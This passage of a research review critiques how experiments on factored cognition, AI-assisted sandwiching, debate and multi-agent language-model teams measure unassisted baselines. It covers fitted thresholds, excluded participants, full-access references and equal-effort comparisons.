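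In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which finally included a measured baseline. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument that the claim was true, whether or not it was, and another expert added quotations to rebut it. Each argument came in three sizes:

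- At depth 0, judges saw the claim alone.
- At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it.
- At depth 2, the argument had intermediate claims, each with its own quotations, and a judge saw only one step.

Judges estimated the probability that each claim was true. At depth 0, their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right on 20 of the 51 claims. Random guessing would score that low or lower about 8% of the time, so the result is consistent with chance. If the 51 choices were independent, the judges' real accuracy was probably between 27% and 53%. They evidently couldn't tell from general knowledge or the wording which claims were true.

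For the larger arguments, Ought combined several judges' answers at each step by taking a percentile, such as the median or one close to the lowest answer. It accepted a claim only if the result at every step was above a threshold. It chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth, after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

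| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per claim | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Ought said that it analysed the 49 claims with enough judgments, but its counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51.

### How much the fitted thresholds matter

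Choosing settings after seeing the results can make any method look better. The judges in the depth-0 column did no better than chance, yet the best settings gave them an accuracy of 0.55, slightly above the 0.51 they would have scored by rejecting every claim.

The depth-2 result depends heavily on the percentile of judges' answers and the threshold used. Accuracy was 0.69 with the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest answer any judge gave, and a threshold of 23%. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, it fell to 0.55, the same as the fitted score for judges who had seen no argument. Ought had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but found the comparison unhelpful because the experiment had changed so much.

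The sample is also small. Even if Ought had fixed the settings in advance, 34 correct decisions out of 49 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to 82%. Ought published all the judgments, so a researcher could choose the settings using half of the claims and measure accuracy on the other half, but each half would have only about 25 claims.

Another of Ought's results depends less on the fitting. Ought looked for arguments with at least one very weak step, defined as a step where the 25th percentile of the judges' answers was below 25%. Nine of the 25 arguments for false claims had such a step, compared with one of the 24 for true claims. If Ought had fixed the 25% threshold beforehand, chance would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that judges who see one step can spot some bad arguments, and Ought concluded no more than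 that.

The experiment is weaker evidence that splitting an argument helps. Each judge at depth 1 sees the whole argument, so the effect of splitting appears only in the comparison with depth 2. Judges were correct 33 times out of 51 at depth 1 and 34 out of 49 at depth 2, and Ought said that its results did not show whether the two differ. Some judges at depth 2 also had more to read, up to 600 characters compared with 400, so even a clear difference could have come from the extra text.

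### The comparisons Ought did not make

The most important group missing from the experiments is ordinary judges who read the full review. The answer key came from the experts who wrote the claims, and Ought later doubted some of their views. Under the settings it used to study mistakes, Ought found that three of the nine claims counted as wrongly accepted were not necessarily false, and that the truth of five of the 12 counted as wrongly rejected was ambiguous. It examined only the claims on which the judges and the key disagreed, so the rest may have had similar problems.

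Without full readers, the room for improvement over the baseline is also unknown. Suppose that the unassisted baseline is 50% and the depth-2 score of 69% is sound. The method would have closed 42% of the gap between the baseline and full readers if full readers had agreed with the key on 95% of the claims, and 63% if they had agreed on only 80%. The comparison would have taken little time, since a review of about 5,000 characters takes less than four minutes to read.

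Two other groups of judges would have helped explain the gain over depth 0. One could have received a few hundred characters of the review with no argument, to show how much any extract helps. The other could have seen a whole depth-2 argument at once, as judges in an ordinary debate do. If the second group had done as well as the judges who saw single steps, the benefit would have come from the arguments, not from dividing them up.

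Ought listed other weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims, knew the experiment's purpose, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 arguments, so the results may not apply to claims chosen without the method in mind. Many judges also saw several steps of the same argument. Ought asked them whether this had affected them and excluded the judgments of those who said it had, but this check relies on judges noticing what influenced them.

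Ought planned to move on to deeper trees and much longer texts. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, said that the results did not seem very conclusive. He asked what had happened to the further experiments, because he had found no later report. Stuhlmüller has described Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant, as the natural continuation of the work with human participants. Elicit splits research questions into subtasks for language models, and Ought wanted it to keep up with models trained to do the whole task at once.

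## Workers without help in AI-assistance and debate experiments

Ought measured a baseline only in its 2020 experiment. Researchers who tested AI assistance and debate from 2022 onwards usually included one, often with questions from QuALITY. Without help, their participants scored from 49% to 70% on these questions. The experiments differed in how many options a question had, how much of the story people could read, and which participants the researchers kept.

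### The first sandwiching test

Bowman and colleagues used QuALITY and MMLU for the first sandwiching experiment. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. It had no time limit, but participants could not use the web or any other outside resource.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it. They could question the chatbot any way they liked. The published scores cover four of the five people on each test.

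| | QuALITY | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Model alone, plain question | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| One person with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| People with full access | 93.5% (vote of three) | 90% (estimate) |

The model did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a second model rated highest. A person with the model still beat this by about 10 points on both tests, and beat a person working alone by 28 points on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU. An easier batch of questions would be unlikely to explain the gains over working alone, even if the four participants had always given identical answers, so that each score rested on only 100 independent answers.

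Both baselines were low enough for a benefit from the model to show. After correction for guessing, a person working alone knew about 31% of the answers on QuALITY and 43% on MMLU. Participants seemed to realise how little they knew. Their average confidence without the model was 38% on QuALITY and 54% on MMLU, slightly below their uncorrected scores. Asking for confidence is an easy extra check on whether a task is too hard, though it can't replace the score.

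Combining people's answers in a vote weighted by their confidence helped much more on MMLU than on QuALITY. This may be because people who know different facts can pool them on MMLU, while hurried readers of the same QuALITY story can all miss the same point. On MMLU, the vote of four people who never spoke to each other matched the model's best score alone. Decomposition experiments also use several people per question, so their teams should have to beat this vote as well as the individual average.

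The QuALITY baseline is surprisingly low. Pang and colleagues' readers scored 48.2% under a 45-second limit, and Bowman and colleagues' participants did no better in five minutes, which is enough to read about a quarter of a story. This may be partly because the five minutes also covered reading the question and options. Pang and colleagues also paid for each correct answer, whereas Surge AI paid by the hour, although Bowman and colleagues thought that everyone had made a serious effort. With only 100 questions, random variation could also have hidden a modest benefit from the extra time. Another reason for the low baseline is that the average leaves out the best reader.

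### The two participants left out

One person scored 89% on QuALITY without help, while the other four averaged 49%. On MMLU, one person scored 84% and the others averaged 57%. Both people beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues excluded the two because sandwiching assumes that participants lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply. They considered whether the two had cheated, but their other dealings with them suggested unusual talents for speed-reading and trivia.

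Including these two people raises the unassisted averages considerably:

- QuALITY: (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 ≈ 57%
- MMLU: (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 ≈ 63%

The headroom shrinks from 45 points to 37 on QuALITY and from 33 to 27 on MMLU.

The exclusion doesn't undermine the finding that the model helped people on average. If the two excluded people had gained nothing from the model, the average gain across all five people would still have been 23 points on QuALITY and 15 on MMLU. To cancel the gain on MMLU, the person who scored 84% alone would have had to score about 11% with the model. On QuALITY, even a score of zero would not have canceled the gain.

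Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing the two people created a selection effect, which they call real but unavoidable, and that it makes it harder to observe cases where assistance doesn't help at all. Luck explains little of this effect. If five people each had a 50% chance on every question, the best of them would score about 56% on 100 questions, and dropping that person would lower the average by only 1.5 points. A score of 89% is far too high to be luck, so the exclusion changed the kind of person the baseline describes.

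Researchers could avoid much of the problem by setting a cut-off and testing recruits on separate questions, without help, before the experiment starts. The baseline would then describe people who fall below a known level, and nobody could adjust that level after seeing the results. In this experiment, participants answered the unassisted questions last, so researchers could identify the two people from their scores only after all the assisted work was finished.

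### The average worker or the best one

The claim that one limited worker can't do a task may mean that a typical worker can't do it or that no worker in the group can. The 2022 results support the first claim and contradict the second. The average participant clearly needed help with QuALITY, but the best reader scored 89% working alone. The other four scored 86%, even with the model's help and after combining their answers by vote. The same pattern held on MMLU, with scores of 84% and 78%.

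The average performance of workers without help is the right baseline for judging whether a method would help ordinary staff check an AI system's work. Factored cognition usually involves the stronger claim that a team can do what none of its members could do alone. A larger team is more likely to include someone who can do the task alone, as with Ought's relay. If one recruit in five can, a team of five has a 67% chance of including at least one.

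If we treat the two tests as one sample, two out of ten is compatible with a true share of such people between about 3% and 56%.

An able worker in the group matters only if the rules let that person use their ability. A cap on how much text workers see limits fast and slow readers alike, but with a five-minute limit, someone who reads 1,000 words a minute can finish a QuALITY story. Someone with wide general knowledge can use it on any subquestion, however small. When the limit is on time or knowledge, researchers therefore need to report the best unassisted score as well as the average.

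In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn debate study, people who did well with only the passage also tended to do well when they had quotations and arguments as well, with a correlation of 0.43. Researchers can therefore identify at least some of the ablest people before an experiment. They can also publish every participant's unassisted score, which would have meant only five numbers per test in the 2022 study, so that readers can choose the comparison that suits their question.

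### An estimated expert score and a fixed order

Unlike QuALITY, MMLU had no measured full-access reference. Its 90% was the score that the test's creators thought a committee of experts might reach, and Bowman and colleagues knew of no other reported scores for human annotators. Experts don't always score that high; on GPQA, they answered only 65% of questions in their own fields correctly. If experts would score 80% on MMLU, the headroom would be 23 points instead of 33, and the assisted group's vote, at 78%, would already be close to the limit.

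While piloting the questions on people, Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU. Its maintainers corrected the most systematic ones before the main experiment.

Participants completed the assisted questions first. Any skill they gained from practice would have raised their later, unassisted scores, which biases the experiment against finding a benefit from the model. This bias was probably small, because assisted scores rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half to the second, even though participants saw the correct answer after each question.

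The order could also have exaggerated the benefit. After 100 questions with a chatbot that finds quotations on request, people may have been tired, or reluctant to search a 5,000-word story by hand. The researchers could have measured such effects by having half of the participants start without the model.

### Debates with the passage in view

Parrish's two debate studies, both from 2022, let judges look at the story themselves. Bowman's group at New York University ran both studies, and he presented the first on the AI Alignment Forum as a step towards sandwiching, with reading time standing in for expertise. The group wanted to know whether people could reliably answer questions about a story without anyone spending the 20 minutes or so it takes to read.

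In the single-turn study, the source of the 90-second scores given earlier, Parrish and colleagues hired 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. Besides the condition with only the passage, a second added quotations that a writer had picked in support of each answer, and a third also added the writers' arguments. Workers rotated through the three conditions but never judged the same question twice. The scores depended on which readers in the original QuALITY tests had found the wrong option tempting:

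| Who found the wrong option tempting | Passage only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Nobody in this study read the whole story before judging, but Pang and colleagues' untimed readers reached 93.5% on questions with four options. The baseline therefore left more than 20 points of room for improvement. Quotations raised the scores by 4 to 10 points, so the experiment could detect useful help. Adding the arguments lowered the scores by 2 to 5 points. The null result is informative because neither a high baseline nor an insensitive test can easily explain it.

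However, this result applies to judges who have little time and can search the passage themselves. Workers had 90 seconds, and reading arguments left them less time to search. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with an average of 2.4 quotations of up to 250 characters each. At full length, the arguments and quotations for both answers would total about 370 words, which would take about 90 seconds to read. The median worker in that condition submitted an answer after 57 seconds, so many probably read only part of the material. The study shows that arguments were a poor use of a hurried reader's time, but not whether they would help someone who cannot see the passage.

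For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgment. They chose judges in the opposite way to the 2022 sandwiching experiment, keeping the 16 of 32 pilot participants who did best once they could see the passage. Selecting able judges makes it less likely that careless work will hide an effect, but it raises the baseline and leaves less room for improvement.

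This study had no fully unassisted baseline. Even the judges who saw no arguments received the passage and the quotations from both sides, because the earlier study had shown that quotations help. Those judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly and 17.1% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Of the questions they answered, they got 81% right, about 12 points below Pang and colleagues' untimed readers. Judges who also saw the first arguments got 78% of the questions they answered right. When the researchers raised the reward for abstaining, accuracy on answered questions was 82% to 83% with or without arguments.

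Accuracy had so little room to rise that arguments closing a quarter of the gap would have added only three points, which an experiment with 16 judges could easily miss. The result is therefore weaker evidence against debate than the single-turn result, although the scores show no sign of a hidden benefit.

### Debates about a story that judges can't see

Later researchers withheld the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges saw only the question, two answers, the debaters' arguments and short quotations. Debates between people revealed 3.5% of the story on average. Judges were right 84% of the time in these debates and 74% of the time in consultancies, where a single human adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

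The researchers asked each judge for a probability before the debate began, but did not run a separate group without help. In 91% of debates, the judge's probability was between 45% and 55%. This is good evidence that judges felt they did not know the answer. But a judge who gives one option 52% and the other 48% may still pick the right one more often than chance.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, people who saw only the question and two answers were right 60% of the time, which suggests that people can do a little better than chance. The questions were again hard ones about QuALITY's science fiction stories. This baseline came from a separate run on 24 questions, while the debate score of 88% came from the main test on 47 others. Debate accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across earlier batches of questions and versions of the experiment, so a difference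 between batches is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap. However, the 60% itself could be several points too high or too low.

The full-access scores are less certain than the baselines. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the estimate of 92.5% comes from debaters, who had read the story and rated how correct the official answer was. They knew which answer was official when they rated it, which may have made them more inclined to accept it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* takes its figure of 89% from Pang and colleagues' untimed readers on HARD questions. But it uses only questions that every original untimed reader got right, so its researchers expect the true figure to be higher. If it were 97%, judges in the debates would be nine points below readers with full access instead of one.

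| | Judge's limit | Without debate | With debate | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds with the passage | 62.5–70.2% | 67.7–71.7% | Not measured |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Five minutes with the passage | 74.8%, with quotations | 72–73% | Not measured |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | No story, only quotations | About 50%, from stated beliefs | 84% | 92.5%, estimated |
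| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges | No story, only quotations | 60%, on other questions | 88% | 89%, borrowed |
| The same, model judges | No story, only quotations | 48% | 76% | 92.5% |

The two studies with a hidden story had about 30 to 40 points of room for improvement, and in both, judges did much better with debate than the baseline. The studies also differ in other ways, including the debaters' skill and the number of rounds. The number of rounds probably matters least, since *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds.

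### How much of the gain comes from the quotations

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* measured how much the quotations contribute by varying what its model judges received. The judges did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Human judges in the single-turn study had also done best without the arguments. Much of the gain over an unassisted judge may therefore come from reading the right lines of the story.

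The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet judges were 10 points less accurate with a consultant. Debaters choose quotations knowing that an opponent can supply the missing context, which may make a short selection more useful. An experiment could separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of how it is chosen by adding a group that receives the same number of quotations from a neutral search program.

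The choice of score also affects whether judges appear to benefit. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* scored judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. On average, only judges of human debates did better, with −0.89. The averages were −1.24 for human consultancies, −1.20 for AI debates and −1.16 for AI consultancies. All four groups were right at least 74% of the time, but some judges were very confident in wrong answers, which lowers the score heavily under this rule. Without the penalty for extra rounds, the three lower averages would be roughly the same as the score for saying 50%. Help that raises accuracy can therefore leave a judge's stated probabilities no more useful than before.

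### Judges who need no help and judges who can't use it

Kenton and colleagues compared four model judges of different strength. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than without it. All four did best when they could read the article themselves.

The results were more mixed when nobody had an article. GPT-3.5 gained from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did better without debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that also played the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was already as able as the debaters. A judge can thus fail to gain from debate either because it can't follow the arguments or because it doesn't need them, and its unassisted score helps to show which.

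These tasks had no article to restore, so the closest substitute for a full-access reference is the stronger model's own accuracy, which was 84%. A judge who always agreed with that model would also score 84%, so a debate adds something to the model's answers only if the judge scores higher.

A low baseline alone does not make a task suitable for testing debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* first tried debate on tests where GPT-4 already scored above 70% alone, and debate usually lowered the judge's accuracy. It then tried GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40%, which left plenty of room for improvement. But the debaters, also language models, seemed to lack the knowledge to make a persuasive case for the right answer.

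### Judges who start with an opinion

Some newer studies use each judge as their own baseline. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single consultant.

The first answers make the comparison between methods more precise. After the discussions, the debate group was 10 points more accurate than the consultancy group, but it had started almost two points ahead, so it improved by about eight points more.

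Scores without help also show how much of debate's advantage comes from the harm done by consultants. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, debate finished 15 points ahead of consultancy. Debate had raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy had lowered it by 7.5. A researcher who compared only the final scores could think debate had helped these people twice as much as it did.

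The same problem affects other studies that use consultancy as the only comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments, human and model judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Such a consultant can make people less accurate than they would be working alone, so outperforming consultancy doesn't prove that a method helps.

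Carro and colleagues' judges, who also stated their beliefs first, started at 41.3%. Both starting scores left ample room for improvement, but they measure what people believed at that moment rather than what one person could find out. One person with a search engine and half an hour might settle many claims about COVID-19. To show that a claim is too hard for one person to check, researchers would need another group to research it without an adviser for as long as the judges spent on it.

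## When the limited worker is a language model

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times without the model remembering earlier attempts, so an unassisted baseline costs much less to measure with a model than with a person. But it is harder to be sure that the model is working under the intended limit.

### Setting limits and checking them

Researchers can limit a language model by restricting what it reads, what it writes or which tools it has, or they can choose a weaker model.

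A limit on what the model can read is the easiest to verify, because software assembles everything the model sees. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes models that open a fresh context for each subproblem and pass only the answer back to the computation that requested it. At every step, a fixed rule selects which part of the full record the model sees. An experimenter who saves the text shown in each call can later confirm that no worker saw the rest of the record.

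Limits on how much a model writes are less reliable, partly because many models produce hidden reasoning before they answer. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared one customer-service agent with a team of three built from the same model. The team shared one token limit per conversation, which covered hidden reasoning and messages between agents, and each call was limited to the tokens remaining. The researchers' token counts matched the providers' bills to within 1%. Even so, one provider exceeded the limit by up to 1.8% in three conversations, and the service hosting another model applied the per-call limit only to visible text.

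A model may also use far fewer thinking tokens than its limit allows. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) allowed 1,000 thinking tokens on four-step questions from MuSiQue. They grouped the questions by which system answered correctly. Across these groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 217 to 286 tokens alone, while a team built from the same model averaged 483 to 565. The team did about twice as much thinking under the same nominal limit, although the researchers could measure Gemini's thinking only approximately.

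The simplest check is to count how often the limit stops the model. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) caps conversations between two agents at 50 exchanges. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached the cap in 14.09% of runs and GPT-5 never did, so the cap limited only Flash-Lite.

Taking away a worker's tools, or information about those tools, can make it fail for unintended reasons. In Yang and Shi's team of agents, only the database agent could see the technical descriptions of the tools. About 13% of the planning agent's orders to change the database named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of the orders exactly as written.

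A weaker model is a suitable limited worker only if it does poorly on the test task. On telephone-support tasks, Yang and Shi found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34.0% and GPT-5 mini scored 77.3%, while Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model running on a laptop, scored 94.7%. An experimenter who chose Qwen3.5-4B for its small size would have had almost no room to measure improvement.

### Text that doesn't fit and text that a model uses poorly

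A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. If a document is longer than that, the model can't read all of it in one call, so the access argument from the ten-page ledger applies. But a model may also do badly on text that fits, because accuracy often falls as the input grows.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) separated these problems by varying the length of three kinds of task from about 8,000 tokens to a million. GPT-5, which had a context window of 272,000 tokens, was good at finding a single phrase even in long texts. Its scores fell faster with length on OOLONG, where the model has to classify nearly every entry in a list and combine the results, and faster still on OOLONG-Pairs, where it has to compare nearly every pair of entries. The short versions served as a control, as an untimed test would for a human reader. GPT-5 did better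 on them, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain the drop.

Researchers need different evidence depending on whether the text fits in the model's context window. When it doesn't fit, a score of zero shows only that the model couldn't attempt the question in one call, and a search program might still find the one relevant page. When it fits, a low score shows that the model failed despite having the relevant text, though the cause may be the length of the answer rather than the reading.

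### Recursive Language Models

Zhang and colleagues built a system for both situations. It stores the long text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the main model only basic facts, such as the text's length and opening words. The main model writes code to inspect the text, split it up, pass the pieces to further model calls, and store and combine their answers. This is close to factored cognition, except that the main model can also run searches and calculations. In the main tests, GPT-5 was the main model and the smaller GPT-5 mini handled the pieces.

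| Task and length in tokens | GPT-5, one call | Programming environment, no further model calls | Programming environment with further model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| CodeQA (23,000–4.2 million) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| OOLONG (131,000) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

The jump from 0 to 91.3 on BrowseComp-Plus is the least informative result about splitting work, though it looks like the strongest. The documents did not fit in a single call, but one model that searched them with code scored 88.0 without delegating anything, so the task was not too hard for one worker with a programming tool.

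OOLONG is better evidence because the whole text fits in GPT-5's context window, and the model scored lower with code but no further model calls than when it read the text directly in a single call. Code can count entries but can't easily judge what each one means, so this version had to rely on keywords. Delegation scored 20 points higher than the code-only version and 12 points higher than the single call. The 12-point gain is uncertain because it amounts to only six of the 50 tasks.

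On OOLONG-Pairs, about three-quarters of the improvement over a single call came from the programming environment. The single call probably scored near zero for more than one reason. The correct answer is a long list of matching pairs, and Zhang and colleagues say that solving such tasks requires assembling the output from pieces. A version that required only the number of pairs would show how much of the failure came from having to write the list.

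The researchers also let the delegated calls delegate in turn. On OOLONG-Pairs, the score rose to 65.5 with two levels of delegation and 76.0 with three. But the open model Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two, partly because errors in its code carried over into the delegated calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and a surge in token use. A worker can therefore be too weak to help with a divided task, as well as too weak to do the whole task alone.

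A problem can require more reasoning than a model can do in one call, even when there is little to read. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of interdependent steps, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%, and the recursive system built on it solved 50.6%. Adding hints on how to break the problems down raised this to 65.6%. In mathematics, however, the recursive system scored 5.6% without hints, far below the single model's 26.0%, and it scored 32.0% with hints. In the runs with hints, people had supplied some of the decomposition. For this test, Zhang and colleagues did not report results for a version that could run code but not make further model calls, so the large gains in chess and logic may have come from running programs.

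The recursive system also cost more on the tasks that fitted in the window. An OOLONG task cost an average of $0.14 with one GPT-5 call and $0.43 with the recursive system. That is enough for three separate GPT-5 attempts, and a vote among them might have closed some of the 12-point gap. On OOLONG-Pairs, the system cost about as much as two attempts, but two attempts by a model that scores 0.1 would not come close to 58.0.

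### Repeated attempts

As with Ought's relay, the fair baseline for a team is the same number of workers making separate attempts. If one worker succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each worker has a probability *p* = 0.2 of solving a task, the chance that at least one of *n* = 10 independent workers solves it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A team of ten that solves 80% of such tasks therefore does worse than ten workers working separately, provided that somebody can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program's tests.

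Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, proposed the formula as a model of group performance. Social scientists often cited an earlier experiment by Shaw as evidence that discussion makes groups better at solving problems. Lorge and Solomon asked whether Shaw's four-person groups had simply been more likely to include someone who could solve the puzzle alone.

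| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Formula's prediction for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands crossing a river | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

The formula was consistent with the results for the jealous husbands and the Tower of Hanoi, but not for the missionaries. Lorge and Solomon then considered puzzles with two stages, where one group member might solve the first and another the second. If 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither, a group of four will succeed 61% of the time. In 48% of groups, at least one member could solve the whole puzzle alone. Another 13% of groups succeed only by pooling their members' abilities, which is the kind of success factored cognition is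 about.

They had chosen these percentages to fit Shaw's results, so the example shows only that pooling could explain those results. To measure the percentages, they suggested giving people who fail at the first stage a version of the puzzle with that stage already solved. Experimenters can use the same procedure to test whether a language model can do each step. Hoppe later tested the pooling model in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* and used its prediction as a baseline for judging groups.

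The formula gives too high a figure when some tasks are much harder than others. If a model solves half of the tasks 40% of the time and the rest never, its average success rate is 20%, but it will solve only about half of the tasks in ten attempts at each. Researchers therefore need to run the full number of attempts on each task and count the tasks the model solves at least once.

Even if each worker succeeds only 6.7% of the time, at least one of ten independent workers will succeed half the time. To be reasonably confident that the true success rate on a task is below 6.7%, a researcher would need about 45 failures in a row. Running that many attempts is expensive with people but often affordable with models.

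### What counts as equal effort

For ten bounded workers, "the same total effort" could mean ten separate attempts under the original limit, or one worker with a limit ten times as large. Separate attempts are the right comparison for testing whether splitting a task extends what limited workers can do. Comparing the team with the single larger worker shows whether splitting is a good way to spend the effort. A team that beats the separate attempts but loses to the larger worker is still evidence for factored cognition, even though the larger worker is a better use of the effort.

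*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) sets out rules for comparing a team with a single worker. The rules cover thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, number of independent attempts and use of outside tools. No experiment can make all of these equal, so researchers should state which ones they will match before seeing the results. They can conclude that the team helps only if the single worker had at least as much of each named resource. They can conclude that it doesn't help only if the single worker did at least as well with no more of any named resource.

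The number of attempts can be a poor guide to effort, because members of a team also spend tokens reading each other's messages. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages before every new round. If *r* is the share of tokens in a single attempt that the model writes rather than reads, the debate uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate attempts. For five agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.2, that is 15 + 8 = 23 attempts. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a debate of this size used about as many tokens as 22 attempts. A vote of five would have been much too weak a baseline for showing that the debate helped.

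Many apparent team successes disappear when the baseline is stronger. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt. In 53 of them, the team no longer won when the single model could combine several attempts. Most of those 53 wins had been small enough to be luck. In one study, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, which beat a single run (67.0%) but not a simple vote on the agents' answers before the debate (74.7%). Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the figures don't show how often teams fail in general.

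Beating the equal-budget baseline isn't always enough either. In another test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence about four candidates among five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Every copy saw the criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, but only two of the six that favoured the right one. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The team beat a vote of 30 separate calls that used almost as many tokens, 18.2% to 1.0%, but random guessing would have scored 25%.

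The design verifies the task well because the same worker fails with part of the evidence and succeeds with all of it. The team beat the separate workers by 17 points, but only because the shared criteria had misled those workers so badly. Messages copied from unrelated questions raised the score to 24.8%, more than the real discussion did. All five copies of the model shared all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases, so the low score reflects a failure to share information rather than a problem that no team could solve.

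### Teams against a strong single agent

In most recent comparisons, the single agent gets the whole task and all the text. Tran and Kiela argue that this favours the single agent, because the team's messages are made from the text and so can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. But this argument applies to a perfect reader, and real models can lose track of a long or confusing text.

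Their experiments support both parts of this reasoning. With 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two question sets, compared with 38.8% for the best team design and 36.9% for a planner that handed separate subtasks to workers. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent and the best team were nearly equal. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. But a team working in sequence did better than one agent when the researchers masked 70% of the text or replaced 70% of it with random words, though not when they added irrelevant sentences.

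In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four team designs on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The team's agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately. On PlanCraft, a planning task set in Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8% and the worst team design 17.0%. One agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps, so dividing those steps among several agents mostly added messages.

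Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. They derived this threshold from a regression in which the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single-agent score rises. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would outperform a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

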